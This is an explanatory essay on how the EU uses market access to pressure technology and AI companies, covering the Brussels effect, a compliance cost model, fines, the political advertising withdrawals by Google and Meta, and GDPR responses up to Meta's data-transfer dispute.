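# EU market access as leverage over technology and AI companies

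## How access to a market gives a regulator leverage

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 countries with about 450 million inhabitants and a single market, in which a product that is lawful in one member country can generally be sold in all of them. The EU writes many of the rules that products in this market must meet. A foreign company must follow these rules or give up European sales, and the pressure this choice creates is market access leverage. Since the late 2010s, the EU has used this leverage on technology companies, most of them American, over personal data, social media, app stores and artificial intelligence.

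EU rules can also affect people outside Europe, and scholars call this spread of the rules the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, a company that has changed a product for the EU may choose to sell the changed product everywhere because that is simplest. In its de jure form, other governments adopt the EU's rules in their own laws.

### Who makes the rules and whom they bind

The European Commission ("the Commission"), the EU's executive, proposes new laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the proposal, and both must approve it. The laws that matter most to technology companies are regulations, which apply directly in every member country. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content and transparency on online platforms. The Digital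 Markets Act restricts the conduct of "gatekeepers", the very large platform companies that the Commission has designated under it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI products, including general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform many different tasks.

Several bodies share enforcement. Each country has a data protection authority for the GDPR, and the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is therefore responsible for Meta, Google and Apple. The European Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, and the Digital Services Act for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most other AI products. A company that disagrees with a decision can go to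 court, and these cases often take years.

These laws apply regardless of where a company has its offices. The GDPR covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act also apply to services offered to users in the EU. Most duties under the AI Act begin with "placing on the market", which means first making a product available in the EU. A company without an office in the EU usually has to appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities.

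A legal duty does not by itself put pressure on a company. Authorities can collect a fine from a company's European subsidiaries and bank accounts, and they can threaten its European sales, but they can do little beyond issuing a decision against a company that has no assets or sales in Europe. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition searches, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

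### Bradford's five conditions

The usual account of how European rules spread abroad comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who set it out in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and expanded it into a book of the same name in 2020. Bradford argued that the EU could shape business practice abroad by regulating its own market, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Maria Patrin (2021), reviewing the book in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalled a small example of this. As a consultant in Brussels, Patrin regularly travelled to Japan to brief manufacturers on the latest EU legislation.

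Not every EU rule spreads beyond the EU. Bradford gives five conditions under which a rule does, and Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, reworked them to predict how far the AI Act, then still a draft, would spread.

A regulator needs a market too large for companies to give up lightly. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the absolute size of the EU market affects whether a company stays, since it determines the profit the company would lose by leaving. The market's size relative to the rest of the world affects whether the company sells its EU version elsewhere, since a company with nearly all its customers outside Europe will find it more profitable to build a separate version for them. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. They add that EU rules can't spread abroad through products that firms sell only at home, as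 in much of the metal industry, but that a few dominant multinationals can all adopt the EU version together, so that none loses out to a rival. Google and Facebook both applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

A large market gives a regulator little leverage without regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the means to punish companies that ignore them. Bradford treats this capacity as a political choice, since a government with a huge market may not want to regulate it. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a well-drafted rule costs less to follow, so fewer companies leave, and that customers abroad may come to see compliance as a mark of quality. If nobody enforces a rule, companies do not change their behavior even inside the EU, so there is no change to spread to other countries.

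The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere in at least one respect, because a company that already meets a tougher American or Chinese standard has no reason to change anything.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule should fall on consumers, who cannot move. A bank can shift its capital to another country when rules become a burden, but people who buy phones and use search engines in Spain stay there, so a company that wants their business must deal with the law there. Siegmann and Anderljung restate this in terms of elasticity, or how much sales fall when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. Companies have reason to stay in the EU market if sales there hold up, and they can sell the European version in countries that don't require it if sales hold up abroad. How well sales hold up depends largely on whether buyers value compliance and whether they can get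 a substitute at a similar price.

They add that supply to the EU can fall even when demand does not, because companies may take longer to bring their products there. For AI, this is a real gap in the simple version of the theory, since a new model may not reach the EU even though Europeans cannot move elsewhere.

Finally, the product must be costly to split into separate versions. If a chatbot has to display a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the company can show it only to Europeans at almost no cost. If the rule concerns training data, the company may need two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", because the two versions diverge early in development. A company that already makes different products for different countries has less to lose by making another, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected little de facto effect in China. They also expected much of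 the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act to change companies' practices only in Europe, because different terms in different countries are cheap to arrange and the practices those laws restrict can be lucrative.

The Brussels effect is a matter of degree, and one requirement of a law may spread beyond the EU while another does not. Researchers call selling a single compliant version worldwide "non-differentiation" and making a separate version for the EU "differentiation".

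Some critics deny that any of this is voluntary. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, counts market access conditions among the "coercive means" by which the EU imposes its rules on other jurisdictions, without regard for local circumstances or the consent of the people affected (*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, 2026). The complaint about consent has some force, since a user in Kenya has no vote in the European Parliament and may get the European version anyway. But where the effect is de facto, the company chose to sell that version in Kenya because a second version cost more than it was worth, not because an EU official ordered it to.

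### The company's two decisions

According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a company must decide whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell one version of its product worldwide or keep a separate version for the EU.

It stays if its EU profit is still positive after the cost of compliance. The choice of version then depends on the business outside the EU. A single worldwide version is the better choice when

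R_c − V_c > R_n − V_n − F_n − D

Here R_c is revenue outside the EU from the compliant product, and V_c is the variable compliance cost of selling it there, which grows with sales. On the other side, R_n is revenue outside the EU from a non-compliant product, V_n and F_n are the variable and fixed costs of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's own rules appears on neither side because a company that stays in the EU pays it either way. Companies are therefore more likely to apply EU rules elsewhere when those rules have a high one-off cost and a low running cost. For example, a company that has already paid for a risk management system can use it in Brazil at almost no extra cost.

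The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a product that meets EU rules is lawful everywhere else. If another country's rules contradicted the EU's, a company would need separate versions of its product to sell in both markets, whatever the cost.

A hypothetical company earns €2.0 billion a year in profit in the EU. Complying with a new EU rule would cost it €0.7 billion a year there, leaving €1.3 billion, so it stays. No other government has a similar rule. Selling the compliant version in the rest of the world would cost €0.7 billion a year in lost sales and running costs, while maintaining a second version would cost €0.2 billion. The company therefore sells the compliant version only in the EU, and users elsewhere see no change.

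If the rule covers model training, offering a second version would mean training a second model, at a cost of €1.5 billion a year. A single worldwide version would be €0.8 billion cheaper, so the company would apply the European rule to all its users.

Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company actually makes the two decisions at the same time. Under the training rule, staying costs the company €0.7 billion in Europe and another €0.7 billion elsewhere. Its EU business is then worth €0.6 billion a year, rather than the €1.3 billion left after the European cost alone. If its EU profit before compliance had been €1.3 billion, it would have had €0.6 billion left after complying in Europe, but the €0.7 billion cost elsewhere would have made leaving the better choice. A rule that companies cannot confine to Europe therefore gives them more reason to leave, although it spreads further if they stay.

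Compliance costs are hard to estimate. The Commission estimated that the draft AI Act's requirements would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, such as hiring software or the AI in a medical device. A study the Commission ordered gave a figure as high as 17%.

The company could also stay in the EU and ignore the rule. If defiance carries a 10% chance each year of a €1.5 billion fine, its expected cost is €0.15 billion, far below the €0.9 billion that compliance and a second version cost together. At that probability, the fine would have to exceed €9 billion to make compliance cheaper. But if there is also a 50% chance that the regulator shuts the company out of the EU for the year, at a loss of €2.0 billion, the expected cost of defiance rises to €1.15 billion and compliance becomes cheaper.

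The value of the company's EU business under each course, in billions of euros a year, is as follows (all figures invented):

| Response | Rule that is cheap to confine to the EU | Rule that reaches into model training |
|---|---|---|
| Comply only in the EU | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| Comply worldwide | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 |
| Defy, with a risk of a fine only | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Defy, with a risk of a fine and of exclusion | 0.85 | 0.85 |

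The more a rule demands of a company's whole business, the more credible the threat of exclusion has to be. At a 50% chance of exclusion, defying the rule that affects training is worth €0.85 billion to the company, while complying is worth €0.60 billion. The company would comply only if that chance exceeded 62.5%. For the rule that is cheap to confine to the EU, the threshold is 37.5%.

A one-year calculation like this makes defiance look somewhat more attractive than it is. A fine normally comes with an order to end the infringement, so paying it only delays compliance, and an exclusion could last longer than a year. Many companies also challenge the decision in court, hoping that judges will overturn it or that the politics will have changed by the time they rule.

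The table omits delay because its cost depends on how long it lasts. A company can launch elsewhere and wait for clearer guidance before launching in Europe, losing some early sales. In the meantime, it usually withholds the product by geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in a given territory. Including delay, a company has five possible responses: comply worldwide, comply only in the EU, delay, leave wholly or in part, and defy or litigate.

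### Fines and the power to exclude

The invented company feared exclusion much more than a fine, but EU laws differ considerably in how far they allow exclusion. The table gives each law's maximum fine and its exclusion power, meaning a legal power to stop a product or service from being offered in the EU. The percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Law | Maximum fine | Exclusion power |
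|---|---|---|
| GDPR | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher | A data protection authority can ban a company from processing personal data, for a time or for good. This stops any service that cannot run without the data. |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | A court can block a service temporarily, as a last resort, if a persistent breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens life or safety. |
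| Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for a repeated infringement | No power to block a service. For systematic breaches the Commission can order the sale of a business and bar acquisitions for a time. |
| AI Act | €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models (whichever is higher) | The Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. National authorities have similar powers over other AI products. |

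The Digital Markets Act has the highest fines of these laws and is the only one without a power to block. This fits its purpose of opening the largest platforms to competitors, since blocking a platform would hurt the businesses that depend on it. The Digital Services Act allows blocking, but few disputes over advertising or recommendation algorithms could meet its narrow conditions. Data protection authorities and the AI Act's enforcers can block in a wider range of cases.

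These fines are maximums, and what matters to a company is the maximum multiplied by the chance of ever paying it, which depends partly on procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would set a five-year time limit for fining AI model providers. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the clock, up to a total of ten years, so a company hoping to wait out an investigation could have to wait that long.

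### What the companies earn in Europe

How much a company fears exclusion from a market depends on the sales it would lose. Annual reports give a rough idea of those sales for the largest American companies, although "Europe" in company accounts covers much more than the EU.

| Company | Year | Revenue from "Europe" | Share of total revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2024 | $38.4 billion | 23% | Europe, including Russia and Turkey |
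| Apple | Fiscal 2025 | $111.0 billion | 27% | Europe, India, the Middle East and Africa |
| Alphabet | 2024 | $102.1 billion | 29% | Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Anthropic | 2025 | At most about $1.5 billion | At most about a third | All revenue from outside the United States |

All of these European figures overstate the revenue the EU could take away, because they include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, which are not EU members. Meta's figure also leaves out some revenue that depends on EU users, because it is based on the advertiser's address. When a Chinese retailer pays to reach shoppers in France, the money counts as Asian revenue. Revenue is also only a loose guide to profit, which is what a company's decision to stay or leave depends on.

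Even so, these three established companies clearly earn roughly a fifth to a third of their revenue in the European region. That proportion changes slowly; Apple's, for example, was 26% a year earlier. Losing the region for a year would cost Alphabet more than any fine in the previous table, including the 20% fine for repeat offenders, which would have been about $70 billion on its 2024 turnover.

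Europe's share of revenue is harder to establish for the AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, on 26 October. Citing the filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. The only regional figure comes from a news item about the listing documents a month earlier. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), about a third of 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47% of sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. Europe's share must be smaller than a third, but how much smaller is unknown.

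OpenAI's revenue is even less well documented. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts it at $13.07 billion for 2025, based on press reports rather than a filing, and the headline figures do not break it down by region.

The AI Act ties fines to turnover in the preceding financial year, so they lag behind the revenue of a company growing this fast. For a general-purpose model provider the ceiling is 3%, which on Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes to about $138 million, less than 1% of what the company took in during the following six months. Losing European customers, by contrast, would cost the company more as it grew.

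### A partial exit: political advertising

Companies rarely face the all-or-nothing choice in the invented example. They sell many products and can withdraw one while keeping the rest. Google and Meta did this with political advertising in 2025.

The EU's regulation on political advertising began to apply on 10 October 2025. According to the news report *Meta to halt political advertising in EU from October, blames EU rules*, platforms must label political adverts and disclose who paid for them, how much they paid, and which election the adverts concern, or risk fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. The regulation also limits the use of personal data to target adverts.

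Google announced almost a year ahead, in November 2024, that it would stop selling political adverts in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Annette Kroeber-Riel (2024), who runs Google's government affairs in Europe, wrote that the definition of a political advert was too broad for Google to identify such adverts reliably in bulk. Kroeber-Riel added that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries, and that key guidance might come only months before the deadline. Google had already stopped selling political adverts in France, Canada and Brazil when it could not immediately meet the rules there.

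Meta followed in July 2025 and stopped delivering the adverts on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company complained mainly about targeting. It said it had to choose between offering an advertising product that worked for nobody, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, and offering no product at all. Meta continued to sell political adverts outside the EU, so the European rule did not extend to its other markets.

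Both companies had an interest in making the law look unworkable, so their statements deserve some suspicion, but the financial figures are consistent with them. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online campaigning, estimates that German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election. Germany is only one country, but it is a large one and this was its busiest campaign period, and the sum is still less than 0.1% of Meta's annual revenue from Europe. A fine of 6% on Meta's 2024 turnover would have been almost $10 billion. When the maximum fine depends on the whole group's turnover and the product earns so little, even a small doubt about whether a company can comply makes withdrawal the cheaper option.

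Who Targets Me argues that the platforms would probably have stayed if the EU had limited the law to transparency and verifying advertisers. This is plausible for Meta but less convincing for Google, whose published objections concerned the definition of a political advert, election data and late guidance. Google could have raised all of these objections to a law that didn't regulate targeting.

The exit mostly hurt campaigners. In LibertiesEU's joint statement, *Google’s Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, civil society groups objected that citizens would have less access to diverse political views. Who Targets Me adds that some parties lost more than others. The AfD, Germany's main far-right party, accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms before the 2025 election. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the centre-right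 CDU and centre-left SPD about five times as much each. The group concludes that the disappearance of the adverts probably contributed to the AfD's result in the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, though the spending figures do not measure how many votes the adverts would have moved.

Some political adverts still got past Meta's ban. Who Targets Me found a few hundred that mentioned German parties, though they had little reach. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same in Ireland, where Meta rejected adverts that broke its rules once it became aware of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce their rules, including on political adverts, during Hungary's election in April 2026. A company that makes a partial exit must still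 tell the forbidden product from the permitted one, which is much the same task that Google had called unmanageable.

The EU has continued to build the system that the regulation requires. A pilot public archive of political advertising opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, a year after Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts, as reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). In November, Commissioner Michael McGrath met stakeholders to review early experience with the law. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) lists clearer law and easier compliance among the meeting's aims. Who Targets Me sees little appetite in the EU for reopening the regulation, and doubts that Google and Meta would resume selling the adverts if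 the EU did reopen it.

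## The GDPR: what companies changed, who left, and why Meta stayed

Google and Meta could give up political adverts in Europe because the adverts earned them little. Personal data is harder to give up because search, social networks, app stores and advertising all depend on it, so a company that wants to serve Europeans has to deal with the GDPR in almost everything it sells. The law has applied since 25 May 2018, long enough for researchers to measure how companies responded in Europe and elsewhere.

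### What the law requires

Under Article 3 of the GDPR, a company with an office or subsidiary in the EU must follow the law for all the data it handles in the course of that office's activities, even data about people in Brazil or India. A company with no such office must follow it only if it serves or monitors people in the EU. Being accessible from the EU is not enough to bring a website under the law, but most commercial sites carry advertising trackers, and recording what a visitor in Spain reads can count as monitoring. A local newspaper in Kansas could therefore come under the GDPR without seeking European readers. Siegmann and Anderljung think this reach helped the law's influence spread by enlarging the market the rules covered.

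Every use of personal data needs a legal ground. The law lists six, and online businesses mostly rely on three: the user's consent, the need to fulfil a contract with the user, and the company's "legitimate interests", unless the user's interests override them. A company may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose. It must explain what it does with the data and report most breaches to the authorities within 72 hours.

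Users also have rights against the company. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, lists seven: to see their data, move it elsewhere, correct it, erase it, stop its processing, object to its use and resist profiling. The right to move data, known as portability, covers only data that the user supplied, and only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. Companies do not have to make their systems compatible with their rivals'.

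Cookie banners in Europe come mainly from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a site stores or reads non-essential data on someone's device. The GDPR raised the standard for valid consent, and the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

The GDPR also restricts exports of personal data. A company may send such data freely to a country whose protection the Commission has declared adequate. To send it anywhere else, the company usually signs standard contract clauses in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Siegmann and Anderljung describe adequacy decisions as an incentive for foreign governments, since a country that raises its standards makes it easier for its own companies to receive data from the EU. Japan strengthened its privacy rules and then received an adequacy decision.

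The lead authority, which is Ireland's for most of the big American platforms, investigates a case and drafts a decision. The other national authorities can object to the draft, and if the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. Ireland's authority therefore controls the pace of a case, but the board can overrule it. A company with no EU headquarters has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it directly, as Italy's did against OpenAI in 2023.

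*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) counts 833 fines that authorities had imposed by March 2026 for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. These fines total just over €3 billion and cover only one kind of breach.

### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide, letting them see, correct, delete and export their personal data with the same tools as customers in Europe. This fits the cost formula well, because Microsoft had to build the tools for Europe anyway and offering them elsewhere cost little. It also gave up little revenue, since most of its income came from software and cloud services, not targeted adverts.

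Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR covers the activities of an EU office wherever the users live, so this arrangement could have given GDPR rights to people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook would move these users, about 1.5 billion people, to contracts with the American parent company.

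Facebook answered that it would offer the same privacy controls and settings everywhere. That promise had some value, but it did not give a user in Nigeria the GDPR's legal protection. Facebook could change the settings whenever it liked, and the user could no longer argue that the Irish authority had a duty to step in.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its non-European users from Irish to American terms in the same month that Microsoft made its announcement, so the contrast with Facebook doesn't show that only Microsoft cared about privacy. A company can give users the right to download their data and still avoid extending its legal liability to another billion people.

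Companies have also limited European protections to Europe when the data was worth more to them elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy, some of whose most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

### Whether other countries got European rights

Examples of single companies can be found to support almost any theory, so researchers turned to larger samples. Privacy policies, in which companies explain how they handle users' data, are the easiest thing to collect.

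For *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (2022), the legal scholar Frankenreiter collected weekly copies of the policies of almost 700 online services over two years. The "California effect" is an older name for the Brussels effect and comes from California's strict car emission rules. Frankenreiter looked at which services changed their policies around May 2018, and whether American services promised Americans the same treatment as Europeans. Most American services gave stronger protection to users in the EU. Google and Facebook, the two companies most people have in mind when they say the GDPR went global, rolled out new policies worldwide, but Frankenreiter describes them as outliers in a summary for ProMarket.

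*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) seems at first to contradict the earlier research. It hand-coded the privacy policies on companies' American and European websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. Marotta-Wurgler explains in NYU Law's *Catching Spills* that she and Davis noticed the pattern by accident while studying privacy policies as contracts. They tried to control for wording from the GDPR and realised how much of it had reached American users.

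The two findings can be reconciled, because one document can serve both continents and still put the European rights in a section headed "If you live in the European Economic Area". The findings also come from different samples. The 75% is therefore good evidence that companies dislike maintaining two documents, but weaker evidence that Americans got European rights. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis say their results are consistent with the cost of running two standards inside one firm. Other causes, such as lawyers copying each other's templates, could produce the same pattern.

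Frankenreiter's weekly data is better for dating the changes, but both studies record only what companies promise. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) looked at what companies did when residents of the EU and of Canada asked for copies of their own data. It found that compliance had improved for Canadians too, although the GDPR does not formally protect them. Canadians already had a right of access under their own law, so companies seem to have neglected that duty until the prospect of large European fines made them set up a proper process, which they then used for everybody. The study covers only one right, though, and that right is cheap to extend once the process exists. It does not show whether companies would give up profitable uses of Canadians' data.

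Companies wrote privacy policies for their language models after the GDPR was already in force, so they could take the law into account from the start. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Pan and colleagues collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They compared successive versions sentence by sentence, found 3,463 edits, and checked them against a timeline of 18 product launches and regulatory actions.

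Almost all the privacy policies used European terms. Five providers, including China's DeepSeek, used the GDPR's term "data controller", and several replaced "personal information" with "personal data". The rights themselves often applied only in certain regions. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, and in February 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, moved its European rights into an addendum. Edits related to a product launch usually came at the same time as the launch, while edits related to regulatory action tended to come later. OpenAI, for example, expanded its policy a month after the Italian order. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act.

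Tao and colleagues treat these matches in timing as correlations, not proof of cause, which is right, particularly with so few companies and events. A company may rewrite its policy because a regulator complained, because a new feature collects new data, or both. The separate European documents are easier to interpret. They exist because the company decided to apply some terms only to Europeans.

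### What happened to tracking

Tracking is a better test than policies because a researcher can load a web page and record which outside companies it contacts. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, sites contacted fewer outside technology providers, especially in ways that involved personal data. Sites aimed at audiences outside the EU also cut back, though the law did not bind them. Most of the providers lost market share, but Google, the largest, gained share.

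The drop among sites outside the law is the best-known evidence that the GDPR changed the web beyond Europe, but it is also the hardest part of the study to interpret. Ideally, sites that the GDPR did not touch would show what would have happened without it. Since they changed too, either the law spilled over to them or something else was pushing every site the same way. Two other developments could have done so. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, broke two months before the law took effect, and browser makers were starting to restrict trackers. Spillover is still a reasonable explanation, because many sites use the same few suppliers and a small publisher can't always be sure that it has no European visitors. Google may have gained because sites that feared liability were quicker to drop obscure ad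 networks than a supplier with a large legal department.

Yu and colleagues loaded the same 525 popular .com sites from servers in ten countries, so that only the visitor's location changed. The 420 sites that loaded properly everywhere made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when loaded from Germany or Spain, and 9.7 when loaded from the other eight countries. The average was highest from California, at 11.7.

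About 73% of the 420 sites displayed a banner in Germany and Spain, compared with 37–46% elsewhere. 119 sites (28%) showed one in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and most of the others showed one in only two or three countries. Yu and colleagues call this a moderate Brussels effect, and say that European law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people while they are in Europe. Even the 28% somewhat overstates the effect, since a banner is the cheapest part of compliance and a site can show one while tracking the visitor anyway.

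This comparison is strong evidence that sites treat Europeans differently, but it cannot separate the effects of the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive, and differences in what advertisers will pay to reach people in each country. The software that visited the sites also never clicked on anything. *RegTrack* (2026), which compared visits from France, Germany and Ireland with visits from places such as Ohio and Mumbai, found that much of the European advantage disappears once the visitor clicks "Accept". Many people click it, so they get less protection than the averages suggest.

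Yu and colleagues also looked at popular local sites in each country, including countries with laws similar to the EU's. South Korea requires consent in advance, much as the EU does, yet 76% of its popular local sites connected to at least one tracker and under 2% showed a banner. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly punished data breaches and left tracking alone, and its local sites track more heavily than those of most other countries in the sample. Building a regulator that companies fear takes much longer than the year or two a parliament needs to copy a statute.

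### Who left

Some companies decided that complying was not worth it and gave up their European users. On the day the law took effect, readers in Europe could no longer open the Los Angeles Times or New York Daily News websites. In August 2018 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in the EU, including those of about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers. USA Today instead made a stripped-down EU site that did not track visitors.

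A regional newspaper sells subscriptions and adverts to people nearby, so it earns almost nothing from readers in Lisbon, and even a small legal bill would exceed that. The GDPR almost certainly caused these withdrawals, because many of the sites told European visitors it was the reason. But the count is weak evidence of how hard the law was to follow, since a publisher with little to lose in Europe had no reason to find out.

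In testimony to the US Senate, Layton, an opponent of the GDPR, named Drawbridge, which left the EU and sold its ad-tracking business, and Verve, a mobile marketing firm that closed its European operation. Williams-Sonoma and Pottery Barn, two American retailers, took their websites offline for Europeans, and the games company Valve shut down an entire player community. Layton also listed Klout, which scored people's influence on social media, but Klout's owner had said that it was already planning to close the service and that the GDPR deadline only brought the date forward. Such lists record companies' stated reasons at best, and it is easier for a company to blame a new European law than a failing product. Some supporters of the GDPR would call the departure of the ad-tracking firms a success.

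Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They worry more about the fall in new apps. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so when fewer are launched, users probably miss out on some they would have liked a great deal.

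A fall of that size just when a law takes effect is hard to dismiss. But every developer in the store faced the same date, so the study has to use timing to infer what would have happened without the law. Google was also changing the store in those years, and removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its rules in 2017 alone. The share of apps lost is also a poor measure of the loss to users, because the store has millions of apps, many of which hardly anyone opens.

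If the estimate is roughly right, it shows a kind of spillover that the five conditions do not describe. A small developer who deletes an app instead of making it compliant usually deletes it for everyone. Users in Canada or Kenya then lose the app because of a European rule and get no extra privacy.

None of the companies in this section that left was close to Meta or Google in size. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* gives a reason. A manufacturer that finds European rules too onerous can ship its goods to another country, but a digital service that leaves Europe cannot make up the lost revenue elsewhere. Serving one more user costs it almost nothing, so it is usually already serving every market it can.

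### Meta and the transfer of data to America

Meta is the only large technology company that said in writing that it might have to leave the EU. The dispute that led to this statement began in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from American internet companies, including Facebook. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student at the time, asked Ireland's data protection authority to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending Europeans' data to the United States.

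At the time, American companies relied on Safe Harbor, an arrangement under which they certified that they followed European-style privacy principles. The Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015. The EU and the United States replaced it with a similar arrangement called the Privacy Shield, and in July 2020 the court struck that down too. In both judgments, the court objected that American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

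After the 2020 judgment, companies could still use the standard contract clauses, but only where the recipient could keep the promises in them. Facebook could hardly promise to refuse a lawful demand from an American intelligence agency. European privacy law conflicted with American surveillance law, and Facebook could not change either. Storing everything in Europe would have solved only part of the problem, since American authorities can also demand data that an American company holds abroad.

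In August 2020 the Irish authority sent Facebook a preliminary draft decision that would suspend the transfers. To gain time, Facebook challenged the authority's procedure in the Irish High Court. It lost in May 2021 but kept sending the data while the authority finished its inquiry.

In its annual report, filed in February 2022, Meta warned that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if there was no new transatlantic data-transfer arrangement and it could no longer rely on the contract clauses. Newspapers reported this as a threat. The German and French economy ministers, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, replied that life without Facebook was very good. Meta then said in a statement that it was absolutely not threatening to leave.

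Both descriptions are partly right. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a court-ordered halt to transfers was plainly one. It also suited Meta for European politicians to read the warning. But it was not very credible as a threat. Meta told investors in April 2023 that about 10% of its worldwide advertising revenue came from adverts shown to Facebook users in EU countries. Based on its 2022 advertising revenue, that is about $11 billion a year, excluding Instagram. Meta would have needed a very good reason to give up that revenue before a regulator forced it to.

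In March 2022 the EU and the United States announced that they had agreed in principle on a third arrangement. Talks had begun in 2020, before Meta's warning. In October President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limited American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. It also provided for a Data Protection Review Court, where Europeans can complain that American agencies have misused their data.

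In May 2023, before the arrangement was complete, the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to then. It gave the company five months to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States and six months to stop unlawfully storing there what it had already sent. The Irish authority had wanted to suspend the transfers without a fine, but other national authorities objected and the European Data Protection Board overruled it.

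On 10 July 2023, with about three months left on the first deadline, the Commission adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which declared American data protection adequate for companies that sign up to it. Meta could move its transfers to the new framework, and the suspension never took effect. Meta appealed against the fine.

Staying had paid off for Meta. Facebook's EU advertising revenue was roughly $30 billion over the three years between the 2020 judgment and the new framework. The fine was only about 4% of that revenue, though it would be a larger share of the profit.

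### Where the framework stands in late 2026

The framework was in force in November 2026, but a challenge to it was pending. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and the court refused in September 2025. According to Clifford Chance's (2025) summary of the ruling, American protection had to be substantially equivalent to Europe's, not identical. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements.

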